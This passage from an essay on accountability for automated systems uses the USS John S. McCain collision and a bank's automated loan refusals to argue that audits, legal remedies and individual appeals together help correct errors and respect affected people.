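Blame can also fall on the person nearest to the accident. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Its captain had learned not to trust a new navigation system and ran it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed some safeguards. Crew members then transferred the steering between stations without realising it, because the notice showing which station was in control was too small. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for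 developing or introducing the system had faced any known consequences.

System-level oversight is meant to prevent this by examining the people who chose and designed the system as well as those who used it. The tracing condition requires at least one of them to be in a position to answer for it, and Green's written justification would help identify that person. But identifying someone does not by itself create a legal claim against them. Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people control AI products at every stage, from choosing the data to testing and tuning, yet the law offers very few remedies when those products are unsafe.

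### Someone to appeal to

A bank could test its program well, monitor it closely and reduce its error rate, yet still leave the translator with nobody to talk to. Crootof and colleagues treat audits as a way to correct a system's errors, and an individual's right to contest a decision as a way to respect the person affected.

The two can also support each other. Suppose ten people appeal against refusals, and the officer who hears their cases finds that six of them are freelancers with irregular incomes. The officer can approve those six loans and report the pattern to the team that sets the program's rules. The team can then correct the rule and search for earlier refusals with the same cause, which would help some of the many people who have a good case but do not appeal. But this works only if the officer has time to notice the pattern and somebody with the power to change the program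 has to answer the report.
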